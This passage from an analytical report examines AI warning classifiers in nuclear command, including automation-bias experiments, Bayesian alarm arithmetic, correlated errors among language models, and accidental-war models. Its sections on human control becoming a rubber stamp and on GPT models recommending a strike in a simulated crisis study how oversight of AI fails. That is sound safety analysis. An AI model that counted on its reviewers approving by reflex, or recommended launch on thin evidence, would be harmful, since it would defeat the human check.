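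The shootdowns also show how much an error rate depends on the denominator. The US Army Research Laboratory gives the friendly-fire rate as 18 percent of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 engagements. This is the chance that a target Patriot fired at was friendly. The risk to a friendly aircraft on each flight was much lower, at about one in 20,000, based on the number of coalition sorties.

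### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Accidents show that both failures happen but don't give reliable rates, because nobody counts how often an operator correctly overrules a machine. Experiments can count those cases. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

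Participants had to say whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each did ten test rounds:

1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.
2. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave its own answer. The experimenters described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.
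3. The participant could keep or change the first answer.

The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right. They also measured each participant's background in AI with questions about knowledge, experience and familiarity. Their model predicts that, in rounds with AI advice, people with the least background would change their answer 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent.

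Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be true, but changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as cause one, so the curve measures how much people relied on advice, not how often they relied on it wrongly. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants gave fully correct answers to both questions testing factual knowledge of AI.

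Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has no good reason to reject wrong advice, so following it hardly counts as automation bias.

### West Point cadets

Kahn and Horowitz, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, later repeated the experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

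| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the second row are lower than the rate an assessor needs, because their denominator seems to include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had advice of either kind, which is close to the 516 reported. The third row comes from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, and its figures are about twice as high. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as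 the public.

The aversion figures have a more serious problem. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, it gave correct advice about 258 times. Counting 229 of these as aversion would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten. The count probably includes rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

We can make a rough correction by assuming that cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice. About 199 of the 258 would then have already agreed with the AI, leaving 59 rounds in which the advice could have corrected a mistake. Cadets would have kept their wrong answer in about 30 of those, or half. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumed accuracy. The aversion rate would be about a quarter if 85 percent of first answers were right, and above 60 percent if 70 percent were right.

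Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that aversion was equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. The published counts support neither conclusion. Measuring aversion would require counting only the rounds in which the advice was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

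The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Cadets may be better calibrated because of their military and AI training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, or they may have been better at recognising the aircraft. The statistical model adjusts for scores from five practice rounds, but these are a crude measure of skill. The groups were also tested at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

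One result suggests that cadets paid more attention than the public to the adviser's quality. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, with little difference between human and AI advisers. The public barely reacted to either description. However, the description was useless in this experiment, because advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others.

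Applying these rates to a warning team would be a mistake. The participants were students who worked alone on pictures of aircraft, and a wrong answer had no consequences. They also answered before they saw the AI's answer, which probably made them more willing to defend their own. The experiment could not detect errors of omission.

### Trust in an AI that is usually right

The aircraft experiments may also underestimate automation bias because the advice was no better than chance. A classifier that good engineers had tested for years would be right far more often, and its users would learn to rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

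An undergraduate thesis tested this in a situation like Petrov's, in which a computer warned of an attack that the other evidence did not support. Its 113 participants read five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

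Some participants also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI, although the student had written it. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a strike.

| Advice in the first four crises | Launched in the fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Reliable every time | 31.4% |
| One obvious failure | 9.1% |

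The percentages fit counts of 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. The increase in the middle row is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it depends on about eight people, so its true size could be much smaller or larger. The last row suggests that seeing a single failure made people check the evidence again.

This student project had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so the participants may have been willing to trust any successful adviser, human or machine. About two-thirds of them reported no relevant expertise, and all the results in the table come from one scenario. The results are reasonable evidence that an adviser's good record can make people less careful, but they cannot be used to estimate how often an officer would accept a false warning.

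The student also gave the task to two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times per condition. With no advice, neither launched in the last crisis. After reliable advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. Newer models may do better, but a government that used a second AI to check the first would need to test whether the second was an independent check.

Professional experience may not protect people either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists received wrong suggestions about mammograms from what they believed was an AI. Their accuracy fell from about 80 percent to between 20 and 45 percent. More experienced radiologists resisted the suggestions better but were still affected. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect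 one.

Reading mammograms resembles the alert classifier's work more than identifying aircraft silhouettes does, because mammograms are ambiguous and their readers are trained. The size of the fall is a good reason not to assume a warning team would behave like the cadets.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 in a meta-analysis. They compared people working with an AI against two baselines, and measured the differences in standard deviations so that results from different tests could be compared.

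| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The second comparison, when people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The second comparison, when the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The last two rows fit the formula above, since people who check an AI that is better than they are can easily reject more correct advice than incorrect advice. The second baseline, the better of the two, is slightly too demanding because the higher of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck. That could explain a small loss, but probably not one of half a standard deviation.

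Decision tasks, in which people chose from fixed options, showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text, showed a gain of 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The language model writes summaries, but the advisers who read them then have to make decisions, so these results do not clearly favour it over the alert classifier.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and her co-authors looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, so newer systems might have solved the problem. A later paper by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), suggests they had not. It used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35.

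The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because most studies never tested the AI alone. The AI agents may also have made mistakes reading the papers, and people checked their work on only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss because it appeared in two almost entirely separate sets of studies.

The 2024 review found that showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference, but in the 2026 review it was associated with larger gains over people working alone. Results varied enormously between studies in both reviews, and neither establishes why. An average over tasks involving hotel reviews, medical images and essays cannot predict how well people and AI would assess a missile alert together.

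The right baseline depends on the decision a government faces. A government that has already ruled out letting a machine decide alone needs to know whether the team does better with the classifier than without it, and these studies are encouraging on that question. The second baseline matters if the government believes that human approval will catch the machine's mistakes, which the studies do little to support.

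### A joint test of the two examples

In a joint test of the alert classifier, testers would randomly assign warning teams to use their current software either alone or with the classifier. Both groups would judge the same recorded alerts within three minutes, and the testers would also score the classifier alone. In some rounds, teams would record their own judgment before seeing the classifier's, so that testers could distinguish teams that rejected its judgment from teams that had already agreed with it. In other rounds, teams would see its output immediately, as they would in actual use.

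Testers need many cases of wrong advice to measure how often a team follows it, and these are hard to collect. If a team saw 60 wrong labels and rejected them all, the rate at which it followed wrong advice could still be as high as 5 percent, by the rule of three (3/*n*). A classifier that is wrong in 1 percent of cases would take about 6,000 alerts to produce 60 mistakes. Testers could plant more mistakes to save time, but the teams would soon learn to distrust the classifier and would check it more carefully than they would in real use.

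Spreading the test over many teams is better. Sixty teams could each see 99 correct labels and then one wrong one, without knowing when it would come. This needs just as many alerts in total, but each team would see the wrong label after a long run of good advice. Finding 60 qualified teams might be impossible. If the assessor uses fewer, they should report the wider uncertainty that results.

Advisers who use the language model need a different test. Testers could give them a brief that leaves out a real threat, along with the original reports and an hour to check. Half of the advisers would believe that a staff officer wrote the brief and half that an AI did, a comparison the thesis lacked. If both groups missed the omission equally often, the problem would be trust in briefs generally, and replacing the model with an officer would not solve it.

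### Control at machine speed

Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that human control of AI-driven warfare will be largely an illusion. They accept, for the sake of argument, that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks. But they point out that the two will not necessarily do better together, because a person may be unable to use those human abilities at the speed the system demands.

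They expect this to go wrong in three steps. First, sensors and autonomous weapons create decisions faster than people can consider them. Second, a queue forms, and each delay makes the next decision more outdated. Third, people clear the queue by approving decisions in batches, accepting the AI's recommendations without checking them, or changing its settings without permission, so the machine in effect makes the decision on each attack that a person formally approves.

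The meta-analyses support their logical point, since people and machines together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. Their main real-world example is weaker because it is one person's account. They quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets, who spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Kahn and colleagues believe that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect.

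The Patriot case supports their conclusion that human approval can become a formality, but it fits less well with their explanation that operators are overloaded. Patriot operators confirmed wrong targets even though there were only nine enemy missiles in a month. Training and trust in the software can make approval a formality without any overload.

Hill and Gerras are writing mainly about conventional war, and nuclear warning in peacetime is very different. The United States held 147 warning conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, or about two a week. The deadline is set by a missile's flight time, which AI does not shorten. Officers in 1979 and 1980 recognised false attacks within minutes. A regional war could change this, because warning teams might have to sort a few possible nuclear missiles from hundreds of conventional ones. The advisers using the language model are the least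 likely to face the problem, because they have an hour to read two pages.

Very short deadlines do not always make people passive, either. The cadets had at most ten seconds to identify an aircraft, yet they seldom switched to the AI's wrong answer. Their task was simple and they could see the evidence for themselves, which may not be true of a team watching an infrared signal.

Even where Hill and Gerras are right about speed, it does not follow that the machine should decide alone. A government could slow the process down, limit what the AI handles, or drop an option that leaves no time to think. Hill and Gerras regard weapons that kill without human approval as probably inevitable. That is a prediction about military competition, and evidence about how people perform under pressure cannot establish it.

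Their central claim can be tested for a particular system. Testers would give teams right and wrong advice under several time limits, first with one alert at a time and then with many at once, and compare how often the teams rejected right and wrong advice. A team that rejects 60 percent of wrong advice and 1 percent of right advice is exercising control. If it rejects 2 percent of both, its approval doesn't indicate whether the machine is right, and requiring that approval doesn't protect against the machine's mistakes.

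## Calculating what an alarm means

An error rate measures how often a warning system is wrong when the truth is already known. Someone who has just received an alarm needs to know the chance that an attack is under way given the alarm, which can be a very different number. If attacks are rare enough, 99 of every 100 alarms will be false even when the system raises only one false alarm in 10,000 checks.

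### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects the two numbers. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of attack after an alarm = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that set off the alarm. The odds before the alarm, known as the prior, come from the base rate and anything else people know at the time. The fraction in brackets, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is the number by which an alarm multiplies the odds.

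The example in this section uses illustrative inputs, which are not estimates for any real system:

- **Prior:** at each check, there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that an attack is under way.
- **Hit rate:** the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks.
- **False-alarm rate:** the sensor raises 1 false alarm in 10,000 checks.

The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. An alarm therefore raises the odds from 1 in a million to 9,900 in a million, which is about a 1 percent chance of attack.

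Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 million checks there would be 100 attacks, and 99 of them would set off the alarm. The remaining checks would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real. At ten checks a day, there would be a false alarm about every 2.7 years and an attack about every 270 years.

The hit rate has less influence on what an alarm means. If it fell from 99 to 50 percent, an alarm would still mean a 0.5 percent chance of attack, but the sensor would miss half of all attacks.

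### A better sensor or a second one

A government could make alarms more convincing by improving the sensor or by adding another. The table compares the two approaches.

| Warning system | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9,900 | 1% |
| One sensor with a tenth as many false alarms | 99,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors of the original quality, both raising an alarm | 98 million | 99% |
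| The same two sensors, if the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 98,000 | 9% |

Alarms from two independent sensors are much stronger evidence of an attack than an alarm from one, because their likelihood ratios multiply. Each sensor gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, so both give one on the same check only once in 100 million. Requiring both to detect an attack slightly lowers the hit rate, to 98 percent.

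In the last row, the second sensor is just as accurate on its own, but some faults affect both. When the first sensor gives a false alarm, the second has a 1 in 10 chance of also giving one, instead of 1 in 10,000. An alarm from the second sensor therefore multiplies the odds that the first alarm is real by only 9.9. Even if the second sensor repeated only 1 percent of the first one's false alarms, a joint alarm would be about as likely to be false as real.

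A second sensor can also show that an alarm is false. If it is working and detects nothing, the chance of attack falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Officers reasoned this way in November 1979, when radars that were working had detected none of the missiles shown on NORAD's screens.

False alarms are too rare to show that the two sensors are independent. By the rule of three, showing that the overlap is below 1 percent would require 300 false alarms from the first sensor, with the second repeating none of them. At one false alarm every 2.7 years, that would take more than 800 years. Testers can introduce faults on purpose, but only those they think of. The case for independence must therefore rest largely on design features, such as separate physical principles, software, data links and power supplies.

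### Common causes

Specialists knew about the danger of common-cause failure long before modern AI. Notes in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarise a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary. Carter thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false information at the same time, unless they shared a way of failing.

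Using separate classifiers for satellite and radar data may not be enough to prevent this. The two could still fail in the same way if their developers had trained both on the same simulated attacks, because any mistake in the simulation would affect both. Realistic test data, as in Lin's 1979 example, could also fool both.

Using a second language model to check the first one's crisis brief raises the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

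Majority votes may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models gave the right answer 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, including about 14 percent where the vote was wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested forecasting, which is closer to an adviser's work. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both answer "50 percent" make the same error whatever happens. The models are also old. Even so, the three studies give good reason to doubt that a second model would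 be an independent check.

### What a reviewer adds

The same formula shows how much a human reviewer contributes. Suppose the original single sensor raises an alarm, so the chance of attack is 1 percent, and a reviewer must confirm the alarm. If the reviewer approves every alarm, the chance stays at 1 percent, because approval is equally likely whether the alarm is real or false. The physicist Richard Garwin feared that decision-makers were already close to doing this. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes his remark that their role is "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

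A more discerning reviewer might confirm 90 percent of real alarms and 10 percent of false ones. Confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by nine, raising its probability from 1 percent to about 8 percent. But this reviewer rejects a tenth of the real attacks that the sensor detects, so the share of attacks missed rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent.

If a second, equally accurate reviewer judged the alarm independently and also confirmed it, the chance of a real attack would rise to about 45 percent. However, requiring both reviewers to confirm would mean rejecting 19 percent of real attacks. If the second reviewer deferred to the first, the chance would stay at 8 percent. Automation bias would make reviewers less useful by increasing the share of false alarms they confirm.

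Sankaran suggests giving part of this job to AI. An algorithm trained on past false alarms would look for evidence that a new alert was also false. This could help if the algorithm had information that the sensors lacked. But the proposed training set contains no real attacks, so the algorithm might learn to find reasons to doubt any alert. If it rejected 90 percent of false alerts and 90 percent of real ones, the system would miss nine attacks in ten, and an alert that passed would be no more credible than before.

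### Alarms in a crisis

The prior rises in a crisis. If it rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original sensor means a 91 percent chance of attack, even though the sensor gives false alarms as often as before.

American procedures appear to have included a rough version of this calculation. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote Blair's account of how NORAD reached a high-confidence assessment. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough. High tension could therefore take the place of a second sensor. Blair also wrote that in a nuclear crisis NORAD would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack.

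This has some logic, since both a crisis and a second sensor raise the odds. But unlike a second sensor, knowledge that relations are tense cannot reveal that the first sensor has malfunctioned. The 91 percent figure also depends on estimating the prior correctly. If people put it at 1 in 1,000 when the evidence justifies only 1 in 100,000, they will think an attack is 91 percent likely when they should think it 9 percent likely.

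False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, for example because an adversary is jamming sensors or moving missiles. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would fall from 91 percent to 50 percent.

People who live through the same crisis can disagree about the prior. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, compares two estimates of the risk during the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. Suppose the illustrative sensor had made ten checks a day for 13 days and any war would have begun with a missile attack. An alarm would then have been 97 percent likely to be real using Kennedy's lower figure, and 43 percent likely using Bundy's upper figure.

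A low prior can also lead a warning team to dismiss a real attack. In peacetime, the first alarm of a real surprise attack would also mean only a 1 percent chance of attack, because the team would have the same information as during a false alarm. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* warns that an enemy could exploit this by persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite, or by causing a series of false alarms beforehand so that they hesitated to report a real attack.

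### When nobody knows the prior

One objection is that nobody knows the prior. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. Expert opinion does not make up for this lack of evidence. Scouras describes a 2005 survey in which 79 national security experts estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

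The objection is correct, so nobody should present "91 percent" to a president as if it were a measurement. But the likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior, and tests of sensors, classifiers and reviewers can measure it, at least for conditions that testers can reproduce. Repeating the calculation with a range of priors can also show which conclusions depend on the prior's exact value.

| Prior at each check | One sensor | Two sensors that share a tenth of false alarms | Two independent sensors |
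|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.999% |

Independent sensors give the most convincing alarm in every row. In the first four rows, a single alarm is probably false, although the priors differ by a factor of 1,000.

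Published forecasts fall within this part of the table. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median answers were 5 percent from the experts and 1 percent from the superforecasters, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. That is about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who wrote a chapter of Scouras's book, estimates the risk that nuclear deterrence will fail at about 1 percent a year.

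At ten checks a day, these three estimates imply a chance of attack after a single alarm of between about 0.1 and 3 percent. These are probably too high, because the forecasts include wars that would not begin with a surprise missile attack on the country receiving the alarm. Even people who disagree twentyfold about the risk of nuclear war should therefore agree that a lone alarm on a quiet day is almost certainly false. They would not agree about an alarm in a crisis, as Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates show.

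The same calculation shows how high the prior must be for an alarm to be more likely real than false. With the original sensor, it must be above about 1 in 9,900. At ten checks a day, a leader who believed a single peacetime alarm would in effect be assuming that attacks happen at least about every 2.7 years.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

Researchers have also tried to calculate how often a false alarm would lead to war. No such war has happened, so they estimate the chance of each step that could lead to one. Hellman compares this to assessing the Concorde airliner before its only fatal crash, in July 2000. Its safety record was perfect until then, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash began with these same two steps, and false alarms are similar early steps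 towards a nuclear war.

Marsh (1985), in *The probability of accidental nuclear war*, developed an early model after six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980. Barrett and colleagues later built a fuller one for the United States and Russia. It is a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In calm periods, a mistaken launch requires several things to happen:

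1. A sensor gives a false indication of attack.
2. A second source seems to confirm it, and officers call a threat assessment conference.
3. They judge the threat serious enough to call a missile attack conference, which brings in the leader.
4. The leader orders a launch.

In the model, an indication from one sensor can also reach the leader during a crisis if staff cannot resolve it in time. The alarm rates came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when the United States held between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's rates were similar. They put the chance of a new crisis at 0 to 6 percent a year, most likely 2 percent, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges.

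| Annual chance of a launch in response to a false alarm | If leaders might launch at any time | If leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Crises account for about half of the 2 percent. With the model's average inputs, crises would take up about 0.16 percent of the time, so a day of crisis would be several hundred times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

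A simplified calculation for calm periods shows how fragile these figures are. Six threat assessment conferences in seven years in each of two countries comes to about 1.7 a year in total. For events that have never happened, Barrett and colleagues use a formula that gives an average probability of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of opportunities. About 32 conferences per country since 1975 without one reaching the leader would give 1 in 34. Barrett and colleagues know of only one warning that reached a leader, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and because no launch followed, the formula gives 1 in 3. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/34 and 1/3 gives about 1.7 percent a year, close to the model's result of roughly 1 percent.

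The one-in-three chance that a leader would launch therefore comes mainly from a lack of data. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his briefcase during the 1995 incident, and excluding that case would raise the formula's estimate to 1 in 2. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the simplified total would fall to 0.05 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but add that the model omits many other ways a war could start by mistake. The alarm data are more than 40 years old because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s.

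The model's comparisons are more useful than its totals, which fits the National Academies' conclusion that relative risks may help decision-makers more than absolute ones. For example, if both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which requires no AI, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

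Cutting false alarms reduced the risk by less than one might expect. This is mainly a result of the model's formula, because fewer past alarms provide less evidence that staff reject them. But Bayes' rule suggests the effect could also occur in practice. In the illustrative example, a tenfold cut in false alarms makes each remaining alarm nine times as likely to be real. If leaders became nine times as willing to act on an alarm, that would cancel most of the benefit.

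The model also treats its inputs as independent unless it includes a link between them. An AI that processed both satellite and radar data would violate that assumption. An assessor who entered only the AI's lower false-alarm rate would conclude that the AI had made war less likely, even if the AI had removed the check that stopped most false alarms from reaching a leader.

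## Weighing false alarms, missed attacks and responsibility

A leader who knew that an alarm meant a 91 percent chance of attack would still not know whether to launch. The decision also depends on how bad it would be to fire at a country that had not attacked and how bad it would be to wait while real missiles arrived, and testing sensors or officers cannot determine either.

### What each error costs

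Let F be the harm of a mistaken launch, and M the extra harm of waiting through a real attack instead of launching at once. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if:

odds of attack > F ÷ M

F includes everyone killed by the launch or the response to it. M includes the missiles lost in their silos, any enemy weapons that a prompt strike would have destroyed, and the risk that the attack kills the leader or cuts communication links before an order goes out. M does not include the cities that the incoming warheads destroy, because a launch does not stop warheads already in flight.

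The table applies the rule to the illustrative sensors from the previous section, in a crisis with a prior of 1 in 1,000. The ratios in the left-hand column are also illustrative.

| F ÷ M | Chance of attack needed | One sensor (91%) | Two sensors that share a tenth of false alarms (99%) | Two independent sensors (99.999%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| 20 | 95% | Wait | Launch | Launch |
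| 1,000 | 99.9% | Wait | Wait | Launch |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | Wait | Wait | Wait |

Two leaders with the same sensors and the same estimate of the danger could therefore reasonably choose differently.

The consequences of an error also change along the chain. If the alert classifier raises a false alarm and the warning team catches it, the error mainly takes up the team's attention, though an adversary may notice any precautions. If the classifier misses a launch that the radars later detect, the warning comes a few minutes late. It can make sense to combine a classifier that reports doubtful alerts with a leader who demands near-certainty, but only if the people in between check the alerts.

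### Surviving forces and the demand for speed

M depends mostly on what would be left after an attack. Because the United States keeps submarines at sea, a president who missed or doubted a real warning would lose ICBMs but could still retaliate. Montoya and Kemp argue in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that, even without the submarines, enough silo-based missiles would survive to do the planned damage to Russia's war-making ability. A country with only a few missiles at known sites could lose all of them by missing one warning, so it might need a different threshold for the same classifier with the same error rates.

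A president whose nuclear forces would survive an attack could take hours to decide. The demand for speed comes from launch under attack. James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that this time pressure makes a president more likely to fail to respond to a real attack and more likely to respond to a false one. He proposed an option called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a response without launching it immediately.

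### Keeping or dropping launch under attack

Defenders of the launch-on-attack option say its main benefit comes before any attack. *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply to Montoya and Kemp in War on the Rocks, argues that its purpose is to deter an enemy, not to save missiles. An enemy who hopes to destroy the silos has to consider that they may be empty. In a letter to the Arms Control Association, Matthew Costlow likewise says that officials of both parties have kept ICBMs on alert because they see a great advantage in it. In *The Case for the US ICBM Force* (2018), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig defends the missiles themselves. He says they help to deter attack and reassure allies, and rejects the charge that they are destabilising.

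According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of launch on warning also point out that no rule requires a president to use it and that American forces can withstand a first attack. Both points make the option seem less dangerous, but the second also weakens the case for having it, because the better the forces can survive an attack, the less the country gains by launching before one lands.

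Montoya and Kemp's central argument is that the United States will retaliate against a real attack with or without launch under attack. The option therefore makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false and a launch would be a mistake. This is nearly right, but it leaves out a real attack that kills the leadership or cuts communications before anyone gives an order. It also does not address the argument from deterrence, which is about how often real attacks happen.

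Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubts that deterrence is the Pentagon's reason for keeping the option. In his 2024 reply to Costlow, also published by the Arms Control Association, he says the danger is an authorised but mistaken launch. He expects Strategic Command to press the president to launch if it believes the warning. He knows of perhaps one attempt to train a president for this decision, in October 1977. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) says cyberattacks have increased the potential for false alerts.

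Nobody has measured the probabilities both sides rely on, but one limit is easy to calculate. Suppose that without the option, the chance of an all-out surprise attack on the United States would be 1 in 10,000 a year. Even if the option deterred every such attack, it would have to add less than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a mistaken launch to be worth keeping, assuming the two wars would be about equally bad. The deterrent benefit is probably much smaller, since the option makes a difference only to enemies who would accept retaliation from submarines and surviving silos but not from the full ICBM force. For a country with America's forces, the case for dropping the option therefore looks stronger.

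A president might still worry about giving up launch on warning alone. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) suggests that the American and Russian presidents should give it up together and stop practicing it in military exercises, so that neither fears making a one-sided concession. However, neither side could easily verify the other's promise, because missiles that can launch quickly look the same whether or not anyone plans to launch them on warning.

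### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union tried to reduce the cost of waiting by making sure that an order to retaliate could go out even if its leaders were dead. Popular accounts describe the result as a machine that launches missiles by itself. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes a system with people in it. "Dead Hand" is a loose name for the whole approach, and Perimeter is one of several communication systems that serve it. Together with *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book that Podvig edited, his account gives this sequence:

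1. Early warning detects an attack, and the leadership issues the preliminary command, which makes a launch order possible.
2. The command posts wait for the order.
3. If no order comes, officers at a central or reserve command post may issue one themselves, provided that the leadership authorised this in advance, that their equipment confirms the loss of contact with it, and that sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.
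4. Perimeter's command rockets take off and broadcast the order for 20 to 50 minutes. Surviving silo-based missiles can launch on this signal without any action by their crews.

Leaders who trusted this system could risk doubting a warning. Podvig thinks they would have waited for nuclear explosions. His view draws on notes by Gennady Khromov, a Soviet defence-industry official, which Podvig published in 2019 on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. The Soviet Union could not rely on two types of sensor to detect an incoming attack, so it needed a procedure that did not depend on a quick decision.

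Other insiders remembered the Soviet plans differently. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collected interviews with Soviet officials for the Pentagon. In one, the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first in a crisis, because knowledgeable leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack. Khromov's account fits the design of the command system better, but both men were recalling secret plans years later. Podvig does not know whether Russia would launch on warning today.

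It is also uncertain whether the system ever had an automatic trigger that would fire the command rockets without an officer. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that the interviewees contradicted each other. The table adds evidence from Podvig's writings.

| Evidence | What it indicates about an automatic trigger |
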